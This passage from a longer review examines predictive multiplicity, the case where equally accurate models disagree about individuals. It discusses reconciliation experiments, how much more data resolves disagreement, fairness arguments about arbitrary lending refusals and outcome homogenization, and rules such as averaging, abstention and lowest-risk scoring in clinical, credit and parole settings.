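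Agreement about group averages tells us only a little about Ana. If she were one of the 200 people in the clinic's example, the clinic would know that 30% was a poor estimate for that group. But the group's 12% average might combine 100 people at 4% with 100 people at 20%, and nothing in either model would show which she resembled. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) argues that calibration within groups can't determine what a score means for an individual, because that would require already knowing which group is the right one. Even unlimited data wouldn't fully solve this problem. Dawid shows that two forecasters who use the same information, and are calibrated on every group they could pick out with it, must agree in the long run. But either could change the forecasts for any finite number of people, including Ana, and still pass the test.

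### How reconciliation performs on real data

In *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025) tested the Reconcile procedure on five datasets about income, crime, credit and similar outcomes. They trained pairs of models on 60% of each dataset, reconciled them on another 20% and tested the results on the rest. In 4,517 runs, the procedure always finished within seven rounds, although the theoretical limit was always at least 344. Disagreement nearly always fell to zero, and errors generally fell too.

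Those results are less impressive for someone in Ana's position. Behzad and colleagues set ε at 20 points, so her ten models wouldn't have counted as disagreeing. They also accepted pairs of models whose squared errors differed by up to 0.05, which is a large gap for yes-or-no outcomes, where predicting the average risk for everyone gives a squared error of at most 0.25. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from repairing a clearly worse model.

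Behzad and colleagues also reconciled whole sets of models one after another, and the order affected the results. On the Adult income data, one order gave a final error of 0.155 and another gave 0.146. On the COMPAS data, the order could change the remaining ambiguity by more than ten percentage points. The method therefore still depends on an arbitrary choice, though choosing the order probably has smaller consequences than choosing a single model. In the one task where they compared reconciliation with plain averaging, averaging had a much lower error. However, reconciliation coped better with bad models. When they replaced members of the set with random predictors, two or three were enough to seriously damage a majority vote or an average, but the reconciled model held up until no good model was left.

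They also prove that if a minority group is large enough, reconciling a model with one that does better for that group will bring the first model's error on the group close to the second's. At the tolerances in their experiments, the group would have to be at least 97% of the population. Even if both tolerances were 1%, it would have to be at least 26%, so an auditor shouldn't rely on this result to protect a small group.

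Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, set a stricter standard, counting any gap above five points as a disagreement. They took the 25 best models on each of four datasets and tried three methods, alone and together:

- Outlier correction changes the recorded outcome of people whose outcome strongly contradicts the models' average prediction.
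- Local patching looks at the people most similar to the person in question, and shifts a model's prediction if it was mostly too high or mostly too low for them.
- Pairwise reconciliation starts with the two models that disagree most, finds the one that did worse where they disagree, and moves it towards a mixture of the observed outcomes and the average of all 25 models.

| Method | Fall in disagreement | Change in accuracy compared with averaging |
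|---|---|---|
| Local patching | 19% to 40% | −4.2% to −0.5% |
| Pairwise reconciliation | 91% to 99.8% | −0.7% to +2.6% |
| Outlier correction and pairwise reconciliation | 57% to 67% | +0.3% to +2.4% |
| All three | 88% to 99% | −0.7% to +2.4% |

Pairwise reconciliation removed nearly all the disagreement with little or no loss of accuracy. But the method produces some of that agreement by design, because it pulls models towards their common average as well as towards the outcomes. The method also can't correct a mistake that all the models share.

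Local patching is meant to fix shared mistakes, but Haghighat and colleagues used only five neighbours for each person, which they say is probably too few. Suppose everyone in a neighbourhood has a 20% risk and a model predicts it correctly. About a third of the time, none of the five neighbours will have had the outcome (0.8⁵ = 0.33), and the patch will lower the correct 20% to zero.

Outlier correction seems the most dangerous of the three methods for predicting medical risks. If 1,000 people each have a 5% risk of a heart attack, about 50 of them will have one. A rule that relabels anyone who fell ill despite a predicted risk below 10% would mark all 50 as healthy, even though their records were correct. Models retrained on those labels would learn that such people never fall ill. The published tables would probably not show this problem, because they count a prediction as correct if it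 is on the right side of 50%. They also use a measure of error among similar people that rewards predictions close to 0 or 1. A clinic should check calibration on the original outcomes before using any of these methods.

### What more data can and cannot settle

More data can resolve only some kinds of disagreement between models. It often helps, since Riley and colleagues warn that many clinical models come from datasets that are too small. In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) trained 59,400 models to estimate whether an ovarian tumour was malignant. They combined 33 modelling approaches, six ways of handling the measurements and training data from three hospitals, and repeated each combination on 100 random samples. They applied all the models to the same 100 patients.

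When only the sample varied, more data greatly reduced the disagreement. The middle 95% of a patient's predictions spanned 22 points on average with 400 training cases and four points with 10,000. The average share of models in the minority on the surgery decision fell from 6% to 1%. When everything varied, the span was still 39 points with 10,000 cases, and the minority share had fallen only from 12% to 11%.

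These figures overstate how much disagreement is arbitrary. A hospital in Leuven has a reason to prefer a model trained on patients from Leuven to one trained in Malmö, and some of the modelling approaches may have been worse. The larger training sets were synthetic, based on 1,022 real patients. The contrast between the two results is still convincing, because a developer can't learn from more cases how to measure a tumour or which kind of model to use.

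Parikh (2026), in *Why are there many equally good models?*, sorts the causes into statistical ones, which fade as data accumulate, structural ones, which need different data or new assumptions, and procedural ones, which come from developers' choices. For a clinic, the remedies look roughly like this:

| Why the models disagree | What helps |
|---|---|
| They learned from different small samples | More cases of the same kind |
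| They use different features, or lack an important one | Measuring the missing features and using them all in one model |
| They learned from different populations or definitions | Data from the clinic's own patients, with one definition |
| They differ by random seed, settings or kind of model | Neither more cases nor more features, as a rule; reconciling or combining the models may help |

Parikh classifies one cause of disagreement differently. Training a neural network can produce several solutions that fit equally well, and he calls this structural, so more data of the same type can't resolve it. That is right if the question is which solution explains the outcome, or how each would behave in a new population. But if two such networks make different predictions for patients like those in the data, the averaging identity shows that it is possible to improve on them without any new kind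 of data.

Adding a feature, such as a new blood test, might move Ana's estimated risk well away from 10%, so that small differences between models no longer affect her treatment. But each extra feature leaves fewer people who match her, so the new estimate may be less certain. Dawid recommends sometimes using less information on purpose, because forecasters can check a cruder forecast more reliably.

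A developer can also test whether retraining would change the predictions much. Eaton and colleagues studied stacking, which combines several models by fitting a regression to their predictions. They prove that the expected squared disagreement between two independently built stacks is at most four times the reduction in error from doubling the number of models. If doubling reduces the error by 0.001, the disagreement is at most 0.004, or a typical gap of about six points. A gap of that size would be fine for many purposes, but it could still move Ana across her clinic's threshold.

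### When to stop trying

The clinic can estimate in advance how many people it needs to tell two predictions apart:

n ≈ 16p(1 − p)/d²

Checking the predictions against outcomes takes about 16p(1 − p)/d² people, where d is the gap between the predictions and p is the risk halfway between them. With that many people, the 95% interval around the observed rate is about as wide as the gap, so at least one of the predictions will usually fall outside it. Predictions of 10% and 30% need only about 64 people. Predictions of 9% and 11% need about 3,600, and the models must disagree in the same direction about all of them. If they disagree that way about one patient in ten, the clinic needs 36,000 records with known outcomes.

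A sensible first step is to check that the models are meant to predict the same outcome and have all the information the clinic holds. If there are enough fresh records, the clinic should then reconcile the models and use further records to check that the corrections reduced the error. If there aren't, it should ask whether it could get more records or do another test on the patient before it has to decide, and whether any plausible result would change the advice. If the answer to either question is no, it should stop, because further corrections would only fit the models to random variation in the records. The clinic would then have to choose Ana's treatment with the disagreement unresolved.

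## Judging whether the person is treated unfairly

When no further evidence can settle a disagreement, somebody still gets the worse of two defensible answers. Suppose Maya applies for a loan. The lender built ten equally accurate models, which differ only by random seed, and deployed one of them. Four of the ten would have approved her, but the deployed model is one of the other six, so the lender turns her down. Her complaint can be set out as an argument:

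1. The lender's reason for using its model is that the model is accurate.
2. Another model the lender could have used is just as accurate and would have approved her.
3. So accuracy is no reason to use the model that rejected her instead of that one.
4. The lender has no other reason for its choice.
5. A lender that refuses somebody a loan owes that person a good reason for deciding the way it did.
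6. So the lender hasn't given Maya the reason it owes her.

Black and colleagues call this a "crisis in justifiability". Accuracy used to look like a sufficient reason because people assumed that there was a single most accurate model, which would have left a lender that wanted accuracy with no choice of model to defend. The argument is also strong because Maya can make it without showing that she would have repaid the loan or that the lender discriminated against her, and she can accept that the lender is out to make money.

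She could complain even if all ten models rejected her. Suppose the deployed model would have approved her if her income were $10,000 higher, while another would have approved her if she had paid off a credit card. If she can pay off the card but can't raise her income, the lender's choice of model has made it harder for her to get a loan next time.

### How much the complaint proves

Step 2 is easier to satisfy than it looks. Black and colleagues acknowledge that, in theory, there is always an equally accurate model that reverses a given person's prediction. Someone could take the lender's model, reverse its answer for Maya, and change one other answer to keep the accuracy the same. An applicant who had defaulted on five loans could point to a model like that too. The complaint has force only if the lender might reasonably have deployed the other model, and it has more force if many such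 models give the same answer. Four models out of ten would therefore be good evidence for Maya, while a single tree out of two million would be almost no evidence.

The argument also doesn't show that Maya should get the loan. If the lender has money for 100 loans, a different model that approves her will reject somebody else, who can make the same complaint. But she can demand a better reason for the choice of model.

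Black and colleagues suggest how a lender could supply one. Before choosing a model, it should write down what it wants besides accuracy, such as reliance on things applicants can change, and why. It should also record how much time and money it had for the search. Several models will usually meet its criteria, so it also needs a defensible way to deal with those. A lender that did all this could tell Maya why it uses its procedure. It still couldn't point to anything about her that explains why she lost out, but neither could someone running a fair lottery.

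### Why one arbitrary refusal may wrong nobody

Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, reject step 5. They work through what people might mean when they call a decision arbitrary, and find no general duty to avoid it in any of these senses:

| What "arbitrary" might mean | Creel and Hellman's answer |
|---|---|
| Unpredictable | An employer may owe it to applicants to use the criteria it announced, but only because they relied on the announcement |
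| Not bound by rules | A model applies the same rule to everybody |
| Impossible to understand | Explanations help people correct false records, improve their chances and expose discrimination, and none of that is about arbitrariness |
| Treating like cases differently | People are alike only with respect to some purpose, so this amounts to saying that the model serves its purpose badly |
| Badly suited to the decision-maker's own goals | Nobody owes it to other people to pursue their own goals efficiently |

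Creel and Hellman think the last sense is closest to what rejected applicants mean. A lender that uses a bad model loses money, which is bad for the lender and for the good borrowers it turns away. But an applicant who objects is in effect claiming that the lender has a duty to do what is good for itself, which they find odd. They accept that arbitrariness matters in criminal justice, where people have other rights that require reasons. Rejecting someone because of their race is also wrong, but it would be wrong even if it were profitable, so arbitrariness isn't what makes it wrong.

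This doesn't fully answer Maya, because all ten models serve the lender equally well and she isn't accusing it of pursuing profit badly. Creel and Hellman themselves discuss a case like this, in which ten of 1,000 job applicants are well qualified. One model picks all ten except Juan, and another picks all ten except Alice. Each model makes one mistake, and the employer has no reason of its own to prefer either. Juan's complaint would be that the employer had a free choice, made it without thinking, and left him to bear the consequences.

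Creel and Hellman come closest to answering this question when they discuss lotteries. An applicant might feel that a lender who refuses a loan at random isn't taking the applicant's interests seriously. Creel and Hellman reply that the lender may hold a lottery because it thinks lotteries are fair. But a lender that deployed the model from seed 17 without noticing it had a choice can't give that reason, because it never held a lottery.

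*When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness in machine learning, defends step 5 directly. It points out that we wouldn't tolerate an employer who hired people by flipping a coin or by the colour of their sneakers, even if plenty of other employers were hiring. Decisions this important should be based on reasons, out of respect for the people they affect. Black and colleagues add that US credit laws seem to require private lenders to have good reasons for their decisions, whether or not the applicant can go elsewhere.

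Maya's case is milder than the sneakers case. Her income and debts largely determined the outcome, and the seed only broke a near tie. But how much milder depends on how well the models predict for people like her. In the Adult income data, where the models disagreed most, even a majority vote did little better than guessing. If lending data are similar, the decision about Maya is closer to a coin flip than the lender's overall accuracy suggests. It seems reasonable to expect the lender to check for such cases when checking takes little effort and the loan matters a lot to the applicant. This duty to take care doesn't require the lender to approve her.

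### Refusal by every lender

If only one lender turns Maya down, she can apply to another, though she loses some time and may end up with a worse interest rate. Creel and Hellman would say the lender hasn't wronged her, while Black and colleagues would say it owes her a better reason, but either way the harm to her is small.

Suppose Maya applies to ten lenders. If each lender independently picks one of the ten models at random, the chance that all ten reject her is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. If they all use the same randomly chosen model, the chance is 60%. The average number of approvals is four in both cases, so sharing a model doesn't make lending stricter for people like Maya, but it does mean that some of them get ten offers and the rest get none.

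Creel and Hellman locate the wrong in uniform judgments across a whole sector, and they call a system that makes them an "algorithmic leviathan". One can arise when everybody buys from the same company, and they report that over a third of the Fortune 100 used the same tool, HireVue, to screen job candidates. Competing companies can also produce one if they train on the same data. Suppose the few graduates of a small college in a widely used dataset all happened to default on their loans. Models from several companies might then learn to reject that college's graduates, and a graduate with excellent finances could be turned down everywhere because of that coincidence.

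Being shut out of credit or work altogether restricts what a person can do with their life, and Creel and Hellman expect many moral theories to object to that. They don't argue the point at length, saying it would take an article or a book. They think the exclusion needs justifying even when the model is sensible. Using a sensible model at least helps lenders meet their goals, which an arbitrary model doesn't, but that may not be enough to justify such a large harm.

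In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) call the pattern outcome homogenization. They draw on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's view that people in a just society must be able to relate to one another as equals, which is hard for someone whom every employer rejects. They think this kind of harm occurs when a person misses every opportunity, or perhaps most of them, but not when a person misses only one. Even total exclusion can be fair. Nobody who fails the bar exam can work as a lawyer, and when there are more applicants than jobs, some people won't get one.

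They also propose a way to measure it:

H = share of people whom every system fails ÷ share expected if the failures were unrelated

If three lenders each reject 20% of applicants and their decisions are unrelated, 0.8% of applicants will be rejected by all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If the actual figure is 4%, five times as high, H is 5. That wouldn't prove the lenders share a model, because some applicants are bad risks on any reasonable view.

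Bommasani and colleagues tested whether sharing training data matters by training sets of models on either the same people's records or different people's, using German credit records and US census data. Sharing the records generally raised H, but in some comparisons the effect vanished or reversed. Error rates were nearly identical either way, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference.

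Sharing a large pretrained model had mixed effects. On photographs of celebrities, models trained from scratch failed the same people more often than models built on the same pretrained model did.

These experiments differ from Maya's situation. The models in each set predicted different things about a person, such as employment and health insurance, and a failure meant a wrong prediction rather than a refusal. The study of 50 language models described earlier is closer to her situation, and those models rarely all turned down the same person. Rejection by every lender is a serious risk if lenders buy the same model, but using similar models doesn't necessarily lead to it.

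Disagreement between lenders can therefore hurt or help a borrower. Black and colleagues cite a study of 500,000 credit files in which 29% of consumers had scores at least 50 points apart at different credit bureaus. The legal scholars Citron and Pasquale took this as a sign that many of the scores were arbitrary, though some of the gap may be due to differences in the records the bureaus held. But a consumer whom one bureau underrates also benefits from having two others. A regulator who required every lender to use the same model would remove the inconsistency, but also Maya's chance of getting a loan elsewhere.

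### Medical advice, where there may be nothing to share out

Ana's clinic, whose models disagree about whether to treat her heart risk, can treat her without depriving another patient, assuming the drug is cheap and plentiful. So, unlike the lender, the clinic can't say that any other choice would only have moved the loss to someone else.

It also can't rely on Creel and Hellman's main argument, because that argument is about organisations pursuing their own ends, and a clinic is supposed to act for its patients. Creel and Hellman say that if a lender had a duty to serve its applicants, breaking that duty would be wrong because the lender had neglected them, and arbitrariness would be irrelevant. By the same reasoning, if the clinic wrongs Ana, it does so by looking after her badly.

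Maya's argument doesn't fully apply to Ana either, because it assumes that one answer is better for the person. Maya wants the loan, but nobody knows whether "treat" is better for Ana until she says how she feels about taking a daily pill to avoid a fairly small risk. Ana has a stronger case if she complains that the clinic presented a close call as settled when it knew, or could easily have found out, that its advice depended on the choice of model. The clinic has less excuse than the lender for letting a random seed break the tie, since it can talk to her.

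This changes when treatment is scarce. If ten patients each need an intensive-care bed and only four are available, a model's output that moves one patient up the list means another goes without. The clinic has to share the beds out fairly, much as a lender has to share out its loans.

Repetition matters in medicine too. If every clinic in the country uses the same risk formula, a second doctor will give Ana the same figure, which will look like confirmation. A fault in the formula would affect the same patients wherever they went. But a shared formula also has advantages, because patients with the same facts get the same advice and correcting it once corrects it for everybody. Ten clinics with ten different models would mostly encourage Ana to shop around for the advice she already preferred.

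### Why equal treatment of groups doesn't remove the problem

Organisations often check a model for fairness by comparing its error rates across groups, such as men and women. A model can pass that check even if individuals' results depend on the seed. Two models that are each 90% accurate for both men and women will give different answers for 20% of each group if they make their errors on different people.

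*Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Long, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) proves that ten models can give conflicting predictions about every person even when each model is wrong for only 10% of the people in every group. This result holds when there is no restriction on the kind of model.

Requiring fairness between groups can add to the disagreement, even though it rules some models out. Long and colleagues explain this with a model that consists of a single cut-off. The most accurate cut-off treats the two groups too differently, so the requirement excludes it, and two other cut-offs then tie for best. Anyone who falls between those two gets an answer that depends on which one the developer picks.

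They trained random forests to predict how well American high-school students would do, changing only the random seed, and the forests mostly agreed. Then they applied a standard method for making errors more equal between groups. The gap between groups narrowed and accuracy fell only slightly. Predictions for about half of the students stayed consistent across seeds, but for 20% of students they became comparable to a coin flip, which an audit of accuracy and group fairness would have missed.

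In Brazilian exam data, fairness methods cut the gap between racial groups (the average difference in their true-positive and false-positive rates) from 0.28 to 0.04, while accuracy fell from 67% to 66%. Two of the methods made predictions much less stable for about half of the students, while with another method the models agreed on 90% of cases. In the high-school data, changing how much fairness one method enforced made little difference to the instability, so the cause seems to be how the method works. Developers should still pursue group fairness, which may be their legal duty, but they should measure disagreement again after applying a fairness method.

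Bommasani and colleagues found a similar problem in census data. Models repeatedly got the same individuals wrong more often than chance would predict, but the researchers saw little sign of this when they compared racial groups. A person whom every model gets wrong may not belong to any group that an auditor would think to check.

### Whether the disagreement reaches decisions

A conflict between models may do no harm if a human makes the final decision and isn't swayed by which model's output they happen to see. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) tested this in a real admissions cycle at a highly selective American university.

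The researchers built two models to estimate each applicant's chance of admission, one trained on the previous year's applications and the other on the previous two years'. The two models ranked candidates about equally well on earlier applications, with C statistics of 0.87 and 0.88. Admissions officers saw the estimate as a score from 1 to 10, where 10 meant the top tenth of applicants. For each of 19,545 applications, the researchers randomly chose which model's score to show, and the officers didn't know which model it came from. The experiment was ethically possible because nobody got a score from a model known to be worse.

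The models gave different scores to 73.2% of applicants, or 14,305 people. Among them, showing the higher of the two scores raised the admission rate by 0.42 percentage points (standard error 0.33), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The overall admission rate was 5.44%.

The 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to +1.1 percentage points, so the result doesn't exclude an effect large enough to matter to applicants. Only about 4% of the applicants with conflicting scores got in, so one percentage point would change their chances by around a quarter. Roughly 7,150 of them had their lower score shown, and one percentage point would have meant about 70 fewer places for that group.

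The results for larger disagreements are also less reassuring than the paper suggests, because some signs in the published breakdown seem to be reversed. When the first model's score was three points higher than the second's, the university admitted 5.3% of applicants if officers saw the higher score and 1.6% if they saw the lower one, but the paper lists this as a negative effect of the higher score. The same reversal affects every entry for applicants to whom the first model gave a higher score, but not the overall figure of 0.42.

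With the signs corrected, the published rates for gaps of two to six points combine to about 4.2% admitted with the higher score and 3.1% with the lower, a difference of 1.1 percentage points with a standard error of about 0.4. Nobody planned this comparison in advance, and the effect is reversed for gaps of one point and of five, so the difference could still be due to chance. But officers may have responded when the models disagreed substantially.

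Lee and colleagues point out that a true null result could mean either that the officers paid little attention to the score or that they used it but sensibly ignored modest differences. The experiment's results fit both explanations. Admission rates did rise steadily with the score, which the researchers take as evidence that the scores mattered to decisions. However, the models were built to predict whom the university would admit, so the same pattern would appear even if no officer had ever looked at a score. The experiment also didn't test other sources of arbitrariness, such as which officer happened to read the file.

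These officers were experienced and also read essays and recommendation letters, and the university told them to treat the score as a rough guide and never as a cut-off. A lender that approves loans automatically has nobody to consider a model's output alongside other evidence, so whenever its models conflict, the applicant's outcome depends on which one the lender uses. Omar makes his own decision after asking a chatbot about his fever, but he has no medical training and perhaps no other advice to weigh against the answer.

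Even trained professionals sometimes follow risk scores. Lee and colleagues cite a study of felony sentencing in Virginia, where higher scores led judges to give longer sentences. An organisation that relies on human reviewers to correct for disagreements between its models could repeat the admissions experiment to test whether they do.

### The questions that decide a case

The first thing to consider is how much is at stake, including whether anybody can undo the decision later. If equally good models disagree about which advertisement to show someone, nobody needs to justify the choice. But the choice does need justifying when a child-protection agency uses a model to help decide whether to investigate a family. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* observes that parents who lose a child because of a false prediction will take little comfort from hearing that it was the most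 accurate one available.

The deployer should then ask whether a better answer for this person would mean a worse one for somebody else. If so, each person is owed a fair way of deciding who gets the better answer, but not the better answer itself. If not, the deployer needs to explain why it doesn't look at the case again or let the person choose.

Repetition is harder for a single organisation to see. A lender knows which company sold it a model but probably not how many competitors bought the same one, so a regulator may be able to find this out more easily. Repetition also happens over time, since an applicant who returns to the same lender every year with similar finances will keep getting the same answer from the same model.

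The alternatives have to be ones the person can use. A second lender may not be a usable alternative if it charges three times the interest. There is often no alternative to a government agency, and a single refusal can then exclude someone as completely as ten refusals from private companies.

Finally, it matters whether the deployer can give a reason for using this model that it would be willing to tell the person directly. For example, the deployer could say that it compared ten models and chose the one that makes the fewest mistakes about people with short credit histories. Having picked the model that finished training first would not be such a reason.

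A benefits agency's model might refuse a disabled man a carer when four of ten equally good models would have approved him. He needs the carer to get out of bed. If everyone who qualifies is legally entitled to a carer, approving him doesn't deprive anyone else. He can't apply to another agency, and the same model will assess him again next year. If the agency can't explain why it uses that model instead of one of the other nine, it is treating him unfairly on either view, and it should reconsider his case without waiting for him to complain.

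## Choosing what to recommend when models conflict

Ana's clinic still has to give her an answer. Even after trying reconciliation, it may be left with ten models that put her heart risk at 6, 7, 7, 8, 9, 9, 11, 12, 13 and 14%, and it offers treatment from 10%. What she hears then depends on the rule the clinic uses to turn the ten predictions into one recommendation:

| Rule | What Ana gets |
|---|---|
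| Keep one model | No treatment under six of the models, treatment under the other four |
| Average the predictions | 9.6%, so no treatment |
| Take a majority vote | No treatment, by six to four |
| Abstain unless 90% of the models agree | No answer |
| Refer her to a doctor | Whatever the doctor decides |
| Offer treatment if any model does | Treatment |
| Pick a model at random | Treatment with probability 0.4 |

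The clinic can justify its rule with reasons that apply to all its patients, which it can't do for a random seed. This makes the choice of rule less arbitrary than the choice of model, even if the two may seem equally arbitrary.

### Keeping one model

A single model is cheap to run, and it gives the same advice to patients with the same facts. The clinic can easily defend keeping one model if it has a good reason to prefer it, such as better calibration among women of Ana's age or a formula short enough for a doctor to check by hand.

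Keeping only one model doesn't have to reduce accuracy. Haghighat and colleagues compared several rules with averaging 25 models. On two of their datasets, a randomly selected model was 1.2% and 4.2% less accurate than the average. The best single model was about as accurate as the average on one dataset and 2.6% more accurate on the other. A developer with good evidence that one model is the best may therefore lose no accuracy by keeping it, but may lose quite a lot by keeping whichever model finished training first.

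The usual reasons a developer might give for choosing a model, such as careful tuning and the best validation result, are weaker than they sound. In each group of 50 networks that Lockfisch and colleagues trained, the network whose settings they had tuned did not stand out, and some of the others did better. Careful tuning is a reason to use those settings, but not to choose one of the 50 networks over another.

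### Averaging and voting

When the models' estimates are averaged, the squared error can't exceed the average squared error of the individual models. Voting counts only each model's yes-or-no answer, so it is less sensitive to one extreme estimate. The two methods can therefore give different recommendations. If Ana's highest prediction were 19% instead of 14%, the average would rise to 10.1% and she would get treatment, but the vote would still be six to four against. In Haghighat and colleagues' two datasets, voting was 0.5% and 0.8% less accurate than averaging.

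An ensemble is harder to inspect than a single formula. Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* that it can also hide the conflict between models, which makes the decision harder to challenge. If Ana sees only "9.6%", she can't tell that four of the models would have recommended treatment.

The ensemble's recommendation is also partly arbitrary, because it depends on which models the clinic happened to train. Suppose 40% of all the models the clinic could have trained would recommend treating Ana. If the clinic trains 11 of them and takes a vote, there is a 25% chance that the majority will recommend treatment. With 101 models, the chance falls to about 2%, so a large ensemble removes most of this arbitrariness.

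The clinic still has to choose which kinds of model to include in an ensemble vote. If it adds five models of another type and they all put Ana above 10%, the vote becomes nine to six in favour of treatment. Training thousands more models of the original type wouldn't show whether the new type belongs in the ensemble. The clinic needs a reason to include or exclude the new type, just as it would for a single model.

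### Abstaining when agreement is too low

The idea of an ensemble that declines to answer when its members conflict comes from Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*. Their selective ensemble works as follows:

1. Train several models that differ only in some random choice, such as the seed.
2. Count the votes for the two most popular answers.
3. Calculate how often a fair coin would produce a split at least this uneven.
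4. If that would happen at most 5% of the time, give the majority answer. Otherwise, abstain.

The method guarantees that, for any given person, the ensemble has at most a 5% chance of giving an answer that differs from the one most models of that kind would give. With ten models, at least nine have to agree to meet that limit, so Ana gets no answer. With five models, the ensemble always abstains, because even a fair coin lands the same way five times in a row about 6% of the time.

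The researchers tested this on seven datasets, mostly about credit and medicine. Among single networks that differed only by random seed, some conflicted on 57% of the cases in a small German credit dataset and on 4–10% in the other six. Ensembles of ten networks never contradicted one another, but they abstained on 29% of the German cases and on 3–6% in the other datasets.

The absence of contradictions is limited evidence of consistency, because the count ignores cases where one ensemble answers and another abstains. Ensembles of five also had no contradictions, but only because they never answered.

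The test also becomes easier to pass as the ensemble grows, because it checks only whether the developer has enough votes to know which side the majority is on. With 20 models, 15 votes (75%) are enough. If the clinic trained 200 models and they split 120 to 80 against treating Ana, the ensemble would pass the test and answer "no treatment", although 40% of its members disagreed. A clinic that wants to abstain on people like Ana should therefore require a fixed percentage of the models to agree, such as 90%.

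Even a fixed level can miss patients whose predictions all lie just below the threshold, so the clinic should also check the margin that Banerjee and colleagues use.

### How well abstention works on medical images

Lockfisch and colleagues tried a stricter rule on their medical images, where 1.2% to 50% of diagnoses depended on the choice of network. They built ensembles of two, five and ten networks that gave a diagnosis only when every member agreed, then compared pairs of ensembles of the same size.

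For one network design tested on abdominal CT scans, two single networks gave the same answer on 95.9% of the images. Two ensembles of ten networks gave the same answer on 97.5% of the images that the first ensemble answered. The improvement is larger than these figures suggest, because on nearly all of the remaining 2.5% the second ensemble must have abstained rather than contradicted the first. Even if the networks were evenly split on an image, the chance that all ten in one ensemble would give one answer and all ten in the other would give the opposite is only a few in a million.

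This probably also explains an odd result on breast ultrasounds, where the figure fell from 90.0% to 87.9% for one design and from 89.4% to 87.0% for another. With so much disagreement, the second ensemble often abstained on images the first had classified. So abstention removes almost all direct conflict between diagnoses, but whether a patient gets a diagnosis or a referral can still depend on which networks the hospital happened to train.

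When the ensembles gave an answer, it was also more often correct. The gain came from images on which the networks had disagreed. The ensembles still made the mistakes that all the networks shared, as on some X-rays. Lockfisch and colleagues think an ensemble of five networks is large enough to reduce conflict substantially, which matters to a hospital that can't afford to train hundreds.

### Who bears the cost of abstention

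Abstaining has consequences for the person waiting for an answer. Meyer and colleagues observe that research on abstention rarely addresses what should happen next, and that in practice often nothing does. A lender that abstains on a loan application has in effect refused it. If Ana's clinic abstains and nobody follows up, she goes without treatment, just as she would if the models had voted against it.

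Developers can at least be explicit about how much an abstention is worth. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) describes a method that uses half of the data to find the best decision rule and others that are nearly as good. For each nearly-as-good rule, it builds a version that abstains wherever that rule and the best one conflict. It then uses the other half of the data to choose among these versions, with a fixed bonus for abstaining. Somebody has to decide how much an abstention is worth when choosing the size of the bonus.

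Suppose a clinic assesses 10,000 patients a year, and a doctor needs 15 minutes to review each case on which the ensemble abstains. If it abstains on 5% of patients, the reviews take 125 hours a year. At the 29% rate from the German credit data, they would take 725 hours, and other patients would have to wait. An agreement rule might also make a group wait more often if the models conflict more about its members. In the COMPAS data, the worst-case search found far more conflict about Hispanic people than about others.

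Referral works best when the doctor can find out something the models weren't given, such as how Ana feels about taking pills every day. If the doctor sees only the facts the models used, Ana's treatment may just depend on which doctor is on duty. People also disagree about the same case, and judges have decided similar cases differently at different times.

A model's original score can still be used after a careful review has changed it. Catalan prisons use a risk tool called RisCanvi, and staff can lower its score if they explain why. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) cites reports that prosecutors have opposed parole by quoting the original high score after staff had reduced it.

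Someone like Omar, who asked a chatbot about his fever, may have no reviewer. His 14–6 split would fail a 90% rule, and a chatbot that declined to answer would leave him without advice. An organisation that abstains should therefore decide in advance who will take the case, how soon, and what the person gets in the meantime.

### Giving the person the benefit of the doubt

Singh and Castillo propose a different rule for RisCanvi, which has supported decisions about parole, prison conditions and rehabilitation since 2009. They collected data on 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019, 39% of which were followed by a return to prison for a new crime during the study period. They then built 78 simple scoring formulas that made almost equally few errors on the training data and had similar error rates for different groups of inmates. The formulas gave quite different weights to the same facts.

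The formulas still mostly agreed. On the 1,881 people released in 2019, two randomly chosen formulas gave the same prediction 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70% of people. Singh and Castillo also prove how low agreement could have been. If r of K models are wrong about a person, r × (K − r) pairs disagree about that person, and total disagreement is greatest when the errors are spread evenly over everybody. If each formula had an error rate of 35%, which is typical of the 78, average agreement could have been as low as about 54%. It was much higher because the formulas tended to be wrong about the same people.

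The 91% figure covers only the formulas that the researchers' search found. They acknowledge that they didn't check whether some other acceptable formula would reverse the prediction for a given inmate, and on the COMPAS data that kind of search revealed far more conflict than retraining did. Still, the result is good evidence that there can be many different models without severe disagreement among them.

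For the remaining 30%, they suggest giving each inmate the lowest risk that any of the formulas produces. This follows the legal principle of *favor rei*, which resolves doubt in the defendant's favour. An inmate usually can't see how the score works, let alone show that an equally good formula would have given a lower one. The rule gives them the lower score without an appeal. Each score still comes from one formula that staff can read, although different inmates get scores from different formulas.

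The table compares the rule with the current tool and with formulas optimised for accuracy alone, using the people released in 2019:

| | Accuracy | Non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | Reoffenders missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current RisCanvi | 71.5% | 5.2% | 84.3% |
| Single formula (average of ten) | 64.6% | 43.0% | 17.0% |
| Lowest risk from 78 formulas | 71.2% | 27.8% | 31.1% |

About 29% of these people reoffended. Compared with a single formula, the lowest-risk rule would therefore have spared roughly 200 people a wrong high-risk label but missed about 75 more reoffenders. Singh and Castillo accept that this would reduce public safety, though the rule would still miss far fewer reoffenders than the current tool does.

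The improvement in accuracy supports the rule less than it appears to. The single formulas wrongly flagged 26% of non-reoffenders in the training data but 43% in 2019, so anything that lowered everybody's estimated risk would have helped. On the training data, the lowest-risk rule was less accurate than a single formula (72% against 76%). Singh and Castillo compared the rule with ensembling, random choice and a highest-risk rule, and found that it had the best average of the accuracy rates for reoffenders and non-reoffenders. They didn't compare it with a single formula with a higher cut-off, which might have done as well. The moral argument for the rule doesn't depend on these results.

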